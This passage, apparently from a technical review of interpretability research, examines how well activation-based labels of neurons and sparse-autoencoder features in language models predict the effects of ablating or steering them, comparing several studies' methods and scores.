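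Another objection is that swapping a single neuron shouldn't change the answer if the model spreads its computation over hundreds of them. Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons partly to address this. They found no task on which swapping one neuron had the expected effect, but swapping all the neurons in a layer, or in several consecutive layers for the middle and later parts of the network, affected every task. The activation ranking narrowed the group only somewhat, since the 20% of neurons that produced most of the effect in the first layer of GPT-2 XL are still 1,280 out of 6,400.

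Later work suggests that neurons are a more useful unit than earlier results implied. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to find the neurons that affect a model's answers. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. On questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded single steps, and steering those groups changed the output. The selection method used information about effects from the start, so small sets of neurons with clear effects can exist even where labels don't help find them.

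A third difficulty is that a failed task doesn't refute a label. A neuron labelled "numerical values" might help to compare two numbers but not to convert miles to kilometres. Huang and colleagues accept this, which is one reason they used two tasks per concept. They argue that one successful task is strong evidence for a label, while each failure reduces confidence in it. That seems right, but failures on only two tasks can reduce confidence by only a limited amount.

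Passing the test also requires more than some labels imply. The word in the source prompt and the word it replaces are both examples of the labelled concept, so a neuron labelled "years" has to carry information about which year it is. A neuron that fired equally strongly on every year would fit the label perfectly, but swapping its value between two years would change nothing. This can't fully explain the labels' failure, because the activation ranking didn't select for differences between years either and still did far better.

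The authors also blame the use of natural language. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or just pizza toppings, so there is no clear prediction to test. They suggest writing explanations in something with fixed meanings, such as a programming language. A more precise label would be easier to test against both the neuron's activations and its causal effects, but a writer who had seen only activating text would still leave out the neuron's effect on the output.

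### Whether SAE features do better

SAE features should do better than neurons if the problem with neurons is that each one mixes several concepts, since researchers designed SAEs to separate concepts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside models, compares the two using interchange interventions. In one task, the concept is the carried 1 in an addition. The model adds 17 and 25, which involves a carry, while researchers set the chosen features to the values they had for 30 plus 47, which does not. If those features hold the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

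The researchers selected features with a trained mask, not by their labels. The mask picked the features whose swaps came closest to producing the expected answers, and the researchers then tested the selection on new examples. They did the same with the plain entries of the vector that each layer passes to the next. They call these entries neurons, though most of the literature reserves that word for units inside a layer. For the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, swaps of plain entries succeeded 47% of the time on average across layers, and swaps of SAE features 38%. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 33% and 32%. For multiple-choice science questions, the swaps targeted the position of the correct answer. Swaps of plain entries succeeded 63% of the time in Gemma and 69% in Llama, compared with 54% and 55% for SAE features.

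On these tasks, SAE features were no better than the units they were meant to improve on. This bears indirectly on labels, because a mask trained on the outcomes of the swaps has a large advantage over a person reading descriptions. People choosing from the same SAE features by label would therefore be unlikely to do better. However, the tasks involve steps in a calculation, and SAE features may be more useful for topics and styles.

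Hoang and colleagues examined something more basic, namely whether a feature has the same effect every time. People who use a label to predict an intervention usually assume that it does. The method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes one feature in many different contexts and compares the resulting changes in the logits. For a context $x$ in which feature $i$ is active, the change is

$$\Delta_i(x)=\mathrm{logits}\big(\hat h(x)-f_i(x)\,d_i\big)-\mathrm{logits}\big(\hat h(x)\big),$$

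where $\hat h(x)$ is again the SAE's reconstruction and $\mathrm{logits}(\cdot)$ gives the model's logits when the vector in brackets replaces the original one. Both runs use the reconstruction, so errors in it don't count towards the feature's effect.

At the layer where the intervention takes place, removing the feature always moves the activation in the same direction, $-d_i$. Later layers combine that change with the rest of the prompt, so the logits can change in a different way each time. To measure how much they differ, Hoang and colleagues scale every $\Delta_i(x)$ to length 1, call the results $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and average the similarity of all pairs:

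$$C_i=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}v_j\cdot v_k .$$

The score is 1 if removing the feature changes the logits in the same proportions in every context. If the effects in two of three contexts point in the same direction and the third is at right angles to both, the score is one third. A feature counts as having a single consistent effect if its score is at least 0.80. The method also tests for looser patterns, such as effects that lie in a plane or in a space of a few dimensions.

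The experiments used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers expected consistency to depend on a feature's role, so they compared two groups, named after programming terms. A value-like feature holds information that stays the same across contexts. For example, a feature for Paris may matter both in a question about France's capital and in a comparison of tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word.

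They found value-like features by training a mask to select those whose swaps change the country that the model associates with a city. Pointer-like features came from four tasks: copying from a list of random words, finding the label that goes with certain trigger words, applying made-up rules, and translating single words. A feature qualified if, in nearly all variants of a task, it was active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts. Translation is a mixed case, because the prompt sets the language but the translated word has to come from the model's training. The table gives the share of features with a single consistent effect and, for value-like features, the share with a looser pattern.

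| SAE type | Value-like, one consistent effect | Value-like, looser pattern | Pointer-like, one consistent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 of 7,715 (0.06%) | 14.0% | 0 of 135 |
| TopK | 14 of 1,167 (1.2%) | 36.3% | 1 of 50 |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 6 of 1,750 (0.3%) | 30.3% | 2 of 54 |

The value-like totals leave out features that had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts. These made up 40 to 59% of the selected features. The pointer-like totals count a feature once for each task that selected it. Besides the three pointer-like features with one consistent effect, only three others showed a clear low-dimensional pattern. Of the rest, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of the patterns the method detects.

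This is expected for pointer-like features. A feature that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so the lists of tokens it affects should overlap little. The result is more surprising for value-like features. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the effect of removing a feature for France depends on the phrasing. In one sentence the model may shift towards another country, such as Japan, and in another towards a different language, such as Spanish.

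These experiments don't test labels directly. The researchers selected features by task and did not look at descriptions of them, so the percentages don't measure how often labels fail. The pointer-like features are also unusual because they are active on nearly every prompt of a task, and the study covers only one layer of one model.

A label can also be correct when the feature's effect on the logits is inconsistent. "Copies the word that came next last time" would accurately describe the effect of a pointer-like feature, even though the feature promotes different words each time. A value-like feature could lower the logit for "France" in every context and still score poorly, because the score covers all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the other logits may change differently in each context. The score also scales every change to length 1, so contexts where the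 feature has little effect count as much as contexts where it has a large one.

The study counts against a common way of using labels. If a feature labelled "France" had one fixed effect, a person could observe that effect in a few prompts and rely on it elsewhere, but hardly any features in this sample allow that. To predict effects, a label would often have to include the context, or describe an operation instead of a topic, and someone writing a label from a list of activating passages has little reason to do either.

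### When other features carry the same information

Removing a feature can have no effect even though the model uses the feature. Suppose two features are both at 1 and later layers compute

$$y=\min(1,\;f_1+f_2).$$

Two features can each be enough to keep an output $y$ at 1, so that removing either one leaves $y$ unchanged but removing both reduces it to 0. Ablating them one at a time would then suggest that neither affects $y$, and a label that correctly linked them to $y$ would appear wrong in both tests.

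In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant character and the personas it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they already knew to be tied to it. They offer two explanations. An SAE often splits one concept over several features, about two or three by their rough estimate, so removing one leaves the others. The model also stores the same information at several token positions, so it can recover information lost at one position from another. They therefore studied the features by steering instead.

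The check is weak evidence, since the paper describes it in one sentence and gives no counts. If the researchers used steering to link features to behaviours, the result could also mean that some features produce a behaviour when forced to high values but play little part in it normally. Their control makes this plausible. When they steered with random directions at a similar strength, 40 to 72% of them, depending on the layer, produced an effect regular enough to pass the consistency check, although most of these effects were much less coherent than those of real features. An ablation that changes nothing can't by itself show whether a feature is redundant or irrelevant.

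*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". On average, the correct name's logit was 3.73 higher than the other name's. Munigety trained an SAE on activations at the end of such prompts and found fifteen features that each fired much more strongly for one name. Ablating one of them reduced this difference by about 0.7 when its own name was the answer, so the features did affect the output in the way their activations suggest. Yet with all fifteen ablated at once, the model still chose the correct name in 98% of prompts.

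Part of the explanation is that a lead of 3.73 can shrink considerably before the wrong name wins and accuracy falls. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE, so information about the names could also have been elsewhere. Features that fired more selectively for their names tended to have smaller causal effects (correlation −0.56), although a correlation over so few features is imprecise. When Munigety changed the wording or content of the prompts, the features' effects weakened considerably even where the features fired as before, so a label tested only on when its feature fires would have kept the same score.

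Ablating features in groups is a partial remedy. Before analysing their pointer-like features one by one, Hoang and colleagues removed each task's whole set at once and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size and similar activity. With the TopK SAE, removing the nine features for the trigger-word task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected sets did more damage in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in the mildest case accuracy fell only to 95.7%. The model may therefore depend on a set of features without needing every feature in it. For the same reason, some of the effects that Guo and colleagues measured by ablating single features may understate those features' roles.

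To test labels in this way, researchers would ablate all the features whose labels mention a concept and compare the result with ablating equally active features whose labels do not. The experiment on GPT-2 XL came close to this design, but it used swaps instead of ablations and did not match the groups for activity. Duplicated information is not a good explanation for the labels' failure there, because groups of the same size had large effects on the answer when the researchers picked them by raw activation.

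## Tests that match labels to steered text

Most of the interventions described so far had one correct outcome, such as a particular year, capital city or name. People who look up a feature by its label often want a less specific effect, such as a story that turns towards a certain subject. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against such effects, using about 12,000 features from four models. They steered each feature while the model wrote freely, then checked whether a judge model could recognise the resulting text from the label alone.

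### The two tests

The study applied an input test and an output test to each description. The input test, described earlier, compares a feature's average activation on five sentences written to activate it with its average on five neutral ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the sentences. It was told to take the description literally and use the description's words, which helps descriptions that name the exact words a feature fires on.

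Input scores for neurons and SAE features are not directly comparable, because meaningless descriptions would score higher for neurons. A neuron has some activation on almost any sentence, so the sentences meant to activate it would have the higher average by chance about half the time. An SAE feature would probably stay at zero on all ten sentences, and the description would fail because the two averages were equal. A score below 50% for SAE features can therefore still be well above chance.

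For the output test, the researchers gave the model three openings: "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:". The model continued each opening four times, for up to 25 tokens, with the feature clamped to a different value each time. This produced a set of 12 short texts, $T_f$. The researchers made two more sets, $T_{f'}$ and $T_{f''}$, by steering two features picked at random. The judge $J$ then read the description $s_f$ and all three sets and had to pick the set that matched. Over $N$ features, the output score is

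$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{f}\mathbf{1}\big[J(s_f;\,T_f,T_{f'},T_{f''})=T_f\big],$$

so a judge that guessed would score one third.

The researchers found a positive and a negative clamping value for each of the two levels of KL divergence mentioned earlier, 0.25 and 0.5, so only six of the 12 texts come from turning the feature up. One feature in the paper has the description "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". At positive values the model wrote about a contagious disease, a migration crisis and an invasion of worms in a barn. At negative values it wrote about two old films, software instructions and the difficulty of getting a job, none of which would help the judge.

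Gur-Arieh and colleagues named Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge in the first version of their paper, from January 2025. In the revised version, they named GPT-4o mini and said they chose it because of its cost. The output scores for Gemma's residual features are identical in the two versions, which suggests that the researchers corrected the name and did not rerun the test.

### Three ways to write a description

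The study compared descriptions based on three sources of evidence. GPT-4o mini wrote all the descriptions, so differences between the three sets should come mainly from the evidence it received.

The first source was top-activating examples, and the paper calls this method MaxAct. For SAE features, the researchers took existing labels from Neuronpedia. They also regenerated the labels of 1,080 features and obtained nearly the same input score (48%, against 46% for Neuronpedia's own). For neurons, they wrote labels from activation data published by the research organisation Transluce. Transluce had also labelled the same neurons, generating several candidates for each and keeping the one with the best simulation score. The paper calls these labels MaxAct++.

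The second method, VocabProj, gives the explainer the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens in the feature's logit-lens list. The researchers chose this variant over projections that used the SAE's encoder or the model's input embeddings after small trials. They scored those trials with the input test, so they didn't tune the choice to the output test.

The third method, TokenChange, measures the effect. The researchers ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, once normally and once with the feature clamped to a high value. If $z_t(p)$ is the logit of token $t$ at position $p$ in the normal run and $z'_t(p)$ the logit in the clamped run, the average change over all positions $P$ is

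$$\delta_t=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big(z'_t(p)-z_t(p)\big).$$

The explainer received the 20 tokens at each end of this ranking. Unlike VocabProj, the calculation includes whatever later layers do with the feature.

### The scores

In each model, the residual SAE features come from the running vector that each layer passes to the next, and the MLP SAE features come from the output of the block in each layer that contains the neurons. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input score first and the output score second. The 95% confidence intervals range from ±1.4 to ±2.8 percentage points.

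| Features | Number | Activation-based label | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | 2,080 | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | 2,080 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | 1,280 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 2,560 | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 |

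The output scores look better than they are because a third of guesses succeed. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses at random, the share of features $k$ that it recognises follows from the score $s$:

$$k=\frac{s-\tfrac13}{1-\tfrac13}.$$

For Gemma's residual features, a label score of 49.2% means that the judge recognised about 24% and guessed another 25% correctly. More than half of the passes would then be luck, so a pass for a single feature is weak evidence that its label is right. For Gemma's MLP features, the judge recognised about 3%, and the confidence interval for the score (35.1% ± 2.1 points) includes the one third expected from guessing. The share recognised was 5% for Llama's neurons, just above chance, and much higher for its residual features, at 58%.

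On the output test, activation-based labels beat VocabProj by 7.6 points on Llama's residual features and roughly tied with TokenChange. Gur-Arieh and colleagues omit this exception when they write in their summary that output-based descriptions beat the labels on this test for all models and feature types. They also mention margins of up to 15 to 30 points, but margins that large occur only on the input test, where the labels lead. The largest lead of an output-based method on the output test is 8.9 points, for VocabProj on the Llama neurons.

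The appendix adds three more feature types, and in two of them the labels did about as well as the output-based methods. On Llama 3.1 8B's MLP features, the labels scored 49.6% on the output test, VocabProj 48.2% and TokenChange 53.1%. On GPT-2 small's residual features, the three scores were 44.1%, 42.8% and 43.4%. On GPT-2 small's MLP features, the labels scored 34.0%, again indistinguishable from guessing, but the output-based methods reached only 38.3% and 36.5%. In three of the seven feature types overall (both Gemma types and the Llama neurons), an output-based method beat the labels with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

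The paper doesn't explain why Llama's residual features are different. Many of them may promote the same words they fire on, in which case a description of their inputs would also describe their outputs. Their low input score doesn't contradict this, since it may mean only that five invented sentences often fail to activate them.

Selecting labels more carefully by their fit to activations did little to improve output scores. The MaxAct++ labels had the highest input score in the study, 89.8%, but their output score was 39.0%, compared with 36.9% for the ordinary labels of the same neurons. The confidence intervals for the two output scores overlap.

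### Labels that pass one test and fail the other

To learn how often a label that correctly predicts activations also predicts effects, one would need both results for each feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report only the average for each test, but the averages set a lower limit on the overlap between success on one and failure on the other:

$$\Pr[\text{passes input, fails output}]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{passes input}]-\Pr[\text{passes output}].$$

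At least 49% of the labels for Llama neurons passed the input test and failed the output test (85.6% − 36.9%). The minimum is 15% for Gemma's MLP features and 7% for its residual features. For Llama's residual features, more labels passed the output test than the input test, so the formula gives no useful minimum. About half of all meaningless labels would also pass the input test, which makes the figure for neurons less striking.

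Across the four feature types in the table, the labels with the best input score had nearly the worst output score, and those with the worst input score had the best output score. But the types also differ in their chance level on the input test and in how recognisable their steered text is, so this is weak evidence about whether a better label for a given feature also better predicts its effect. Paulo and colleagues compared scores feature by feature and, according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, found a negative correlation between several activation-based scores and one based on interventions.

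### What a low output score can mean

A description can fail the output test because it is wrong or because the steered text has no recognisable theme. Scores from output-based methods help separate these explanations. TokenChange descriptions are based on which tokens become more likely under clamping, nearly the same intervention as in the test. Yet on Gemma's MLP features they scored only 40.3%, or 10% after correction for guessing, and the best combined description in the study reached about 50%. Most of the labels' failures on these features can't be because the explainer saw only inputs, since an explainer that saw outputs failed nearly as often.

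Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which would make their features harder to steer. But they had already scaled the interventions to the same KL divergence, so a weak effect on the next token can't be the whole explanation. The effect may instead be spread over many unrelated tokens. The divergence also covers only the first token after each opening, so the effect may fade or change as the model continues writing.

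The difference between labels and output-based descriptions of the same features is therefore better evidence than the labels' score alone. The methods that clearly beat the labels do so by 5 to 9 points, but even this difference may partly reflect the design of the test. The judge had instructions to look for the description's literal words as well as its themes, and a warning that steered text is often noisy but may contain keywords from the description. VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions come from lists of tokens that steering promotes, so their words are more likely to appear in the steered text.

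The negatively steered texts may give the same methods another advantage. Turning a feature far down tends to promote the tokens it normally suppresses. VocabProj and TokenChange give the explainer lists that include both promoted and suppressed tokens, and the explainer doesn't have to separate the two. Activating passages contain no direct information about suppressed tokens.

Whether this advantage is unfair depends on what a label is for. Someone who wants to know which words will appear after steering needs the information in those lists. But the advantage is a problem for the broader claim that output-based descriptions capture a feature's causal role, since the judge could match a few repeated words even if the description captured nothing more general. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also note that token lists may work poorly for features that words don't easily express, such as those that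 track a token's position.

### Random alternatives and artificial values

The two competing sets of text come from random features, which can make the choice easier. Suppose a feature's label is "dogs" and steering it produces text about cats. If the other two sets are about tax law and football, the judge will probably choose the cat text, and the label will pass. A test that drew the other sets from similar features would show whether labels distinguish between closely related effects.

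A label can pass both tests without describing what the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the researchers' blog version of the study, gives the example of a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires most strongly on words such as "inauguration", "election" and "funeral", and promotes words such as "week", "month" and "year". Its activation-based label, "References to political events and milestones", doesn't mention time, but the paper lists it among descriptions that passed both tests. The judge may have connected events with dates or guessed correctly.

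Other parts of the design make the test harder. The judge sees at most 150 tokens written with the feature turned up, in six texts of up to 25 tokens each. The KL levels are modest, so some of those texts may show little sign of the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy and rely on large samples to compensate. This noise lowers the scores of accurate descriptions, while random competitors raise the scores of inaccurate ones, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

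The steering also differs from normal use. The researchers clamped each feature at every token position, although an SAE feature is normally active on few of them. The clamping values may also lie outside the feature's usual range, and the negative ones always do, because these SAE features never fall below zero. The openings are unrelated to the text that normally activates the feature. These conditions are reasonable for predicting what a person will get by turning up a feature on an arbitrary prompt, but less suitable for finding out what the feature does when it activates normally.

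Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, designed an output score closer to normal use. They steer a feature in text where it is already active, usually at the token where it fires most strongly, and record which tokens gain and lose the most. For each token $v$, let $\Delta(v)$ be the change in its logit. $T^+$ contains up to 30 tokens with the largest gains, $T^-$ up to 30 with the largest losses, and $a_v$ is 1 if a judge model decides that the description covers token $v$ and 0 otherwise. The score is

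$$S_{\text{out}}=\frac{\sum_{v\in T^+}a_v\,\Delta(v)-\sum_{v\in T^-}a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v\in T^+}\Delta(v)}.$$

A description earns credit for the promoted tokens it covers and loses credit for the suppressed tokens it includes. Liu and colleagues added the penalty because their first version, which counted only promoted tokens, gave high scores to descriptions broad enough to fit anything. The three-way choice is less prone to this problem, since a description that fits all three sets doesn't help the judge choose.

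TokenChange descriptions of 100 residual features in Gemma 2 2B averaged 27.8% on this score, rising from 10.8% in the first layer tested to 46.1% in the last. The score measures coverage, so it isn't comparable with the pass rates above. The result suggests that a description based on measured effects can still leave out most of what the feature promotes where it is active. This may be partly because TokenChange averages over random passages and partly because the explainer has to reduce a varied list of tokens to a sentence. Liu and colleagues did not score activation-based labels in this comparison.

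They also found that the tokens VocabProj lists for features in shallow layers often resemble the tokens that activate those features, so VocabProj descriptions in these layers partly describe the inputs again. This fits what Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed, that VocabProj's results on the output test improve with layer depth.

Another option is to rate steered text without competing texts. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating feature descriptions, includes a score, called faithfulness, for a feature's causal role in the output. In the version used in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a study of descriptions written in a structured language, a model rates from 0 to 2 how strongly each steered text matches the description, and the researchers discard the 1s. A rating can show that a text is unrelated to the description, whereas the three-way test forces a choice even when no set fits. But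 ratings have no fixed chance level, so interpreting them requires a separate comparison with unsteered text or mismatched descriptions.

### Human checks

In one of two checks with people, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had three graduate students do the judge's task for 100 features, half from Llama 3.1 8B and half from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers analysed the answers with the method of *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which compares a model with each human annotator in turn and gives the model an allowance, here 0.15, because it is cheaper to use. The judge's winning rate was 1, meaning that it had a statistically significant advantage over all three students after the allowance. Under this method, a winning rate of at least one half justifies replacing people with the model.

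The result supports using the judge, but the students saw only VocabProj descriptions, so it doesn't show that the judge is equally accurate on all types of description. If the judge is better at spotting keywords than at connecting a general theme with a text, it could match people on token-based descriptions and still underrate activation-based labels. A similar check with activation-based labels would have been more informative for comparing the two types.

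For the other check, six graduate students rated how well descriptions of 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B captured what activates each feature and how it affects the text. They preferred activation-based labels for describing what activates a feature and VocabProj for describing its effects, consistent with the automated tests. VocabProj's advantage was smaller than the researchers expected, and they suggest that people have difficulty noticing subtle changes across many texts. They also note that the students judged the input side against the same data used to produce the activation-based labels, which may have favoured those labels.

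The students' ratings make it unlikely that the judge alone explains the labels' disadvantage on Gemma's residual features, but the size of that disadvantage remains uncertain. Neither check included the Llama neurons, where the gap was largest.

### Better labels and a newer judge

*SAEExplainer* repeats both tests, using a more recent model, GPT-5.4 mini, to write the test sentences and act as judge. It covers only residual SAE features, 300 from each of two layers in three models. It compares Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, with labels from stronger explainers. The table again lists input scores before output scores.

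| Model and layer | Default label | Label by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 62.7 / 62.7 | 77.0 / 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 70.3 / 57.3 | 86.3 / 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 49.0 / 69.3 | 63.3 / 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 56.0 / 69.0 | 77.3 / 75.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 67.3 / 64.0 | 72.7 / 62.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 38.3 / 33.0 | 46.7 / 40.0 |

The default labels did about as well on Llama 3.1 8B as in the earlier study, so the good result for that model's residual features wasn't limited to the older judge. They scored well above chance in five of the six layers. In the sixth, layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, they did no better than chance, and no other method in the study exceeded 40%.

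Averaged over the six layers, replacing the default labels with GPT-5's raised the input score by 13 points and the output score by 3. Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised them by 11 and 3. A stronger explainer evidently finds much more in the activating passages about when a feature fires, but little more about what the feature does. The output gains are also uncertain at any single layer, since with 300 features, a difference of 6.7 points between two methods had a confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.7.

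The study's main contribution is an explainer model trained to write descriptions that produce high activations. Unlike an ordinary explainer, it receives the feature's direction rather than a set of passages, so its descriptions aren't activation-based labels in the usual sense. Its training rewarded success on the input side alone. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5. In late layers of Gemma 2 9B, the trained explainer's input score stayed above 80%, while its output score fell to the lowest of the five depths tested.

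Selecting descriptions more heavily by activation could reduce their output score. During training, the researchers generated several candidate descriptions per feature and favoured the one whose example texts activated the feature most. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B, when they increased the number of candidates from two to six and then to ten, the descriptions became better at producing text that strongly activated the feature, but their output score fell at each step. The researchers suggest that this selection favours narrow descriptions built around particular trigger words over ones that capture the feature's broader meaning.

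## How many features have effects their labels miss

An average pass rate doesn't show how many features have an effect that their label leaves out. To count them, researchers would need a label for each feature, a reliable description of its effect, and a judgement of whether the label covers that effect. Several studies have done parts of this, mostly on Google's Gemma 2 models.

### Poorly labelled features with clear effects

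Paulo and colleagues proposed a score for descriptions of effects, called intervention scoring. If a description fits what steering does to a text, a reader of the steered text should find the description easier to guess than a reader of normal text. For a description $s_f$ of feature $f$, the score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_J(s_f\mid t_{\text{steered}})-\log p_J(s_f\mid t_{\text{normal}})\big],$$

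where $p_J$ is the probability that a scoring model gives the description after reading a text, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and continuations. Suppose the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after a normal text and 1 in 100 after a steered one. The difference is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. A score of zero means that steering did not make the description any easier to guess.

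The main results come from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the researchers drew 40 passages that activate it, from weakly to strongly, and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires. For ten of these prompts, the explainer summarised the tokens that gained most from steering. For scoring, the model continued each of the other 30 for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature turned up from the last token of the prompt onwards. Steering therefore began where the feature was already active, which is closer to normal use than starting from a neutral opening such as "I think". The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature until the KL divergence was within about 10% of a common target.

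The researchers ran two controls to check that the score doesn't reward just any description. They shuffled the descriptions among the features in one, and replaced the trained SAE with one whose directions were random in the other. Real features with their own descriptions scored higher than both controls, especially under stronger steering. The random directions had no describable effects even in late layers, so the score reflects something that training put into the features.

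One feature at layer 32 makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its activation-based label scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing scores 0.5. The feature fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation, and those passages may have little else in common. An explainer would have to work out what the model is about to predict to describe them accurately, whereas the pattern in the output is easy to see.

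Paulo and colleagues expected other features to be like this one, with labels that score badly because the features are easier to describe by their effects. Consistent with this, they found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and intervention scores. They conclude that many features that activation-based methods would leave unexplained have effects that can be described, but they don't say what share of features this is. The correlation nearly disappeared in early layers, where intervention scores were low throughout and left little to correlate. It also nearly disappeared in the last layer, for which the researchers had no clear explanation.

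The fuzzing score measures the quality of labels written from activating passages, while the intervention score measures the quality of descriptions written from the tokens that steering promoted. The result therefore shows that some features with poor labels have clear effects, but not how well activation-based labels predict the effects of interventions, because the researchers never gave those labels to the scorer along with steered text. A feature with a high fuzzing score and a low intervention score might still have a label that predicts its effect, if the explainer failed to summarise the promoted tokens.

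Gur-Arieh and colleagues' summary of this finding, mentioned earlier, could suggest that both kinds of score were given to the same labels. It also refers to several activation-based scores, but the published paper reports the correlation only for fuzzing.

### One hundred pairs of descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues came closer to a count by manually comparing two descriptions of each of 100 features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers. One was the activation-based label, and the other was the VocabProj description, which an explainer writes from the feature's logit-lens list. They sorted the pairs into four groups, and the table gives one of the paper's examples for each.

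| Relation | Share | Subject of the label | Subject of the VocabProj description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and suspense |
| Complementary | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks and months |
| Output side more general | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
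| Unrelated | 13% | Notable places, organisations and events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

The output side added or changed something in 59 of the 100 pairs, but those 59 labels would not necessarily all mislead a person who steers. For example, someone who turned up the bird feature because of its label would probably get text about birds. The complementary and unrelated pairs, 36 of the 100, are more likely to cause surprises.

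The sample probably overstates how often the two sides agree, because the researchers considered only descriptions that passed both the input and output tests. A label that clearly fails to predict steered text could enter the comparison only if the judge guessed correctly. If both descriptions of a feature had to pass both tests, about four in five of Gemma's MLP features would have been ineligible, because only 21% of their VocabProj descriptions passed the input test in the main experiment.

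Other weaknesses could make the figures too high or too low. The researchers don't report checking whether different people would sort the pairs the same way, and the groups are sometimes hard to tell apart. In the bird example, the label seems at least as general as the VocabProj description. An explainer can also misinterpret a list of tokens. For the feature in the last row of the table, the description based on measured changes in the logits mentions the word "general" and its context. The theme of self-reflection may therefore be partly the explainer's error, in which case the label isn't the only inaccurate description.

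Random error is a smaller problem. With 100 features, the 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 51% for the similar pairs and 8% to 21% for the unrelated ones.

### Features without a label

Features that never fire in the corpus, often called dead, get no activation-based label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that dead features make up as much as 29% of some Gemma 2 SAEs.

The number of features that appear dead depends heavily on the text used to test them. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features in Gemma 2 9B's 131,000-feature SAEs never fired in ten million tokens of web text. That share fell to 5% when they used passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, and to 1% when they kept the short passages but switched to a corpus closer to the SAEs' training data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues relied on Neuronpedia to decide which features were dead, and they describe its sample as 25,000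 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. Many of the features they counted as dead would probably fire in a larger or more suitable sample.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 of these features using evidence about their outputs. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on its output-based descriptions. The researchers also built 1,450 strings from the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. An attempt succeeded if any of these 1,600 prompts activated the feature. They succeeded with 85 MLP features and 491 residual features, which they report as 9.1% and 62%.

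The reported percentages don't match the paper's description of its sample. The paper says the 1,850 features were spread equally across layers and types, which would mean 925 of each type. The 85 MLP successes would then be 9.2%, close to the reported figure, but the 491 residual successes would be 53%, not the reported 62%. The reported percentages imply about 792 residual features and 934 MLP features, or about 1,726 in total, which is more than 100 below the stated sample size. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The safest overall figure is 576 successes out of 1,850, or 31%.

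The successes show that these features can fire, but are weaker evidence that the output-based descriptions were accurate. In 423 cases, the successful prompt was a single token after the marker that begins every text. Only 70 features fired on a sentence Gemini had written from a description. The study also doesn't report a comparison with prompts built from other features' tokens, so some features might have fired on almost any sufficiently varied set of 1,600 prompts.

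In one successful case, VocabProj described a feature in layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B as concerning games, players and game mechanics. The feature fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives, and steering it produced text about game balance, a football video game and a night of bowling. Because the feature had no activation-based label, a person searching those labels for a way to make the model write about games would not have found it.

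Whether such omissions matter depends on the purpose. A feature that almost never fires has almost no effect on the model's ordinary behaviour, so an account of that behaviour can leave it out. The feature can still be useful for steering, because a person can turn it up on any prompt.

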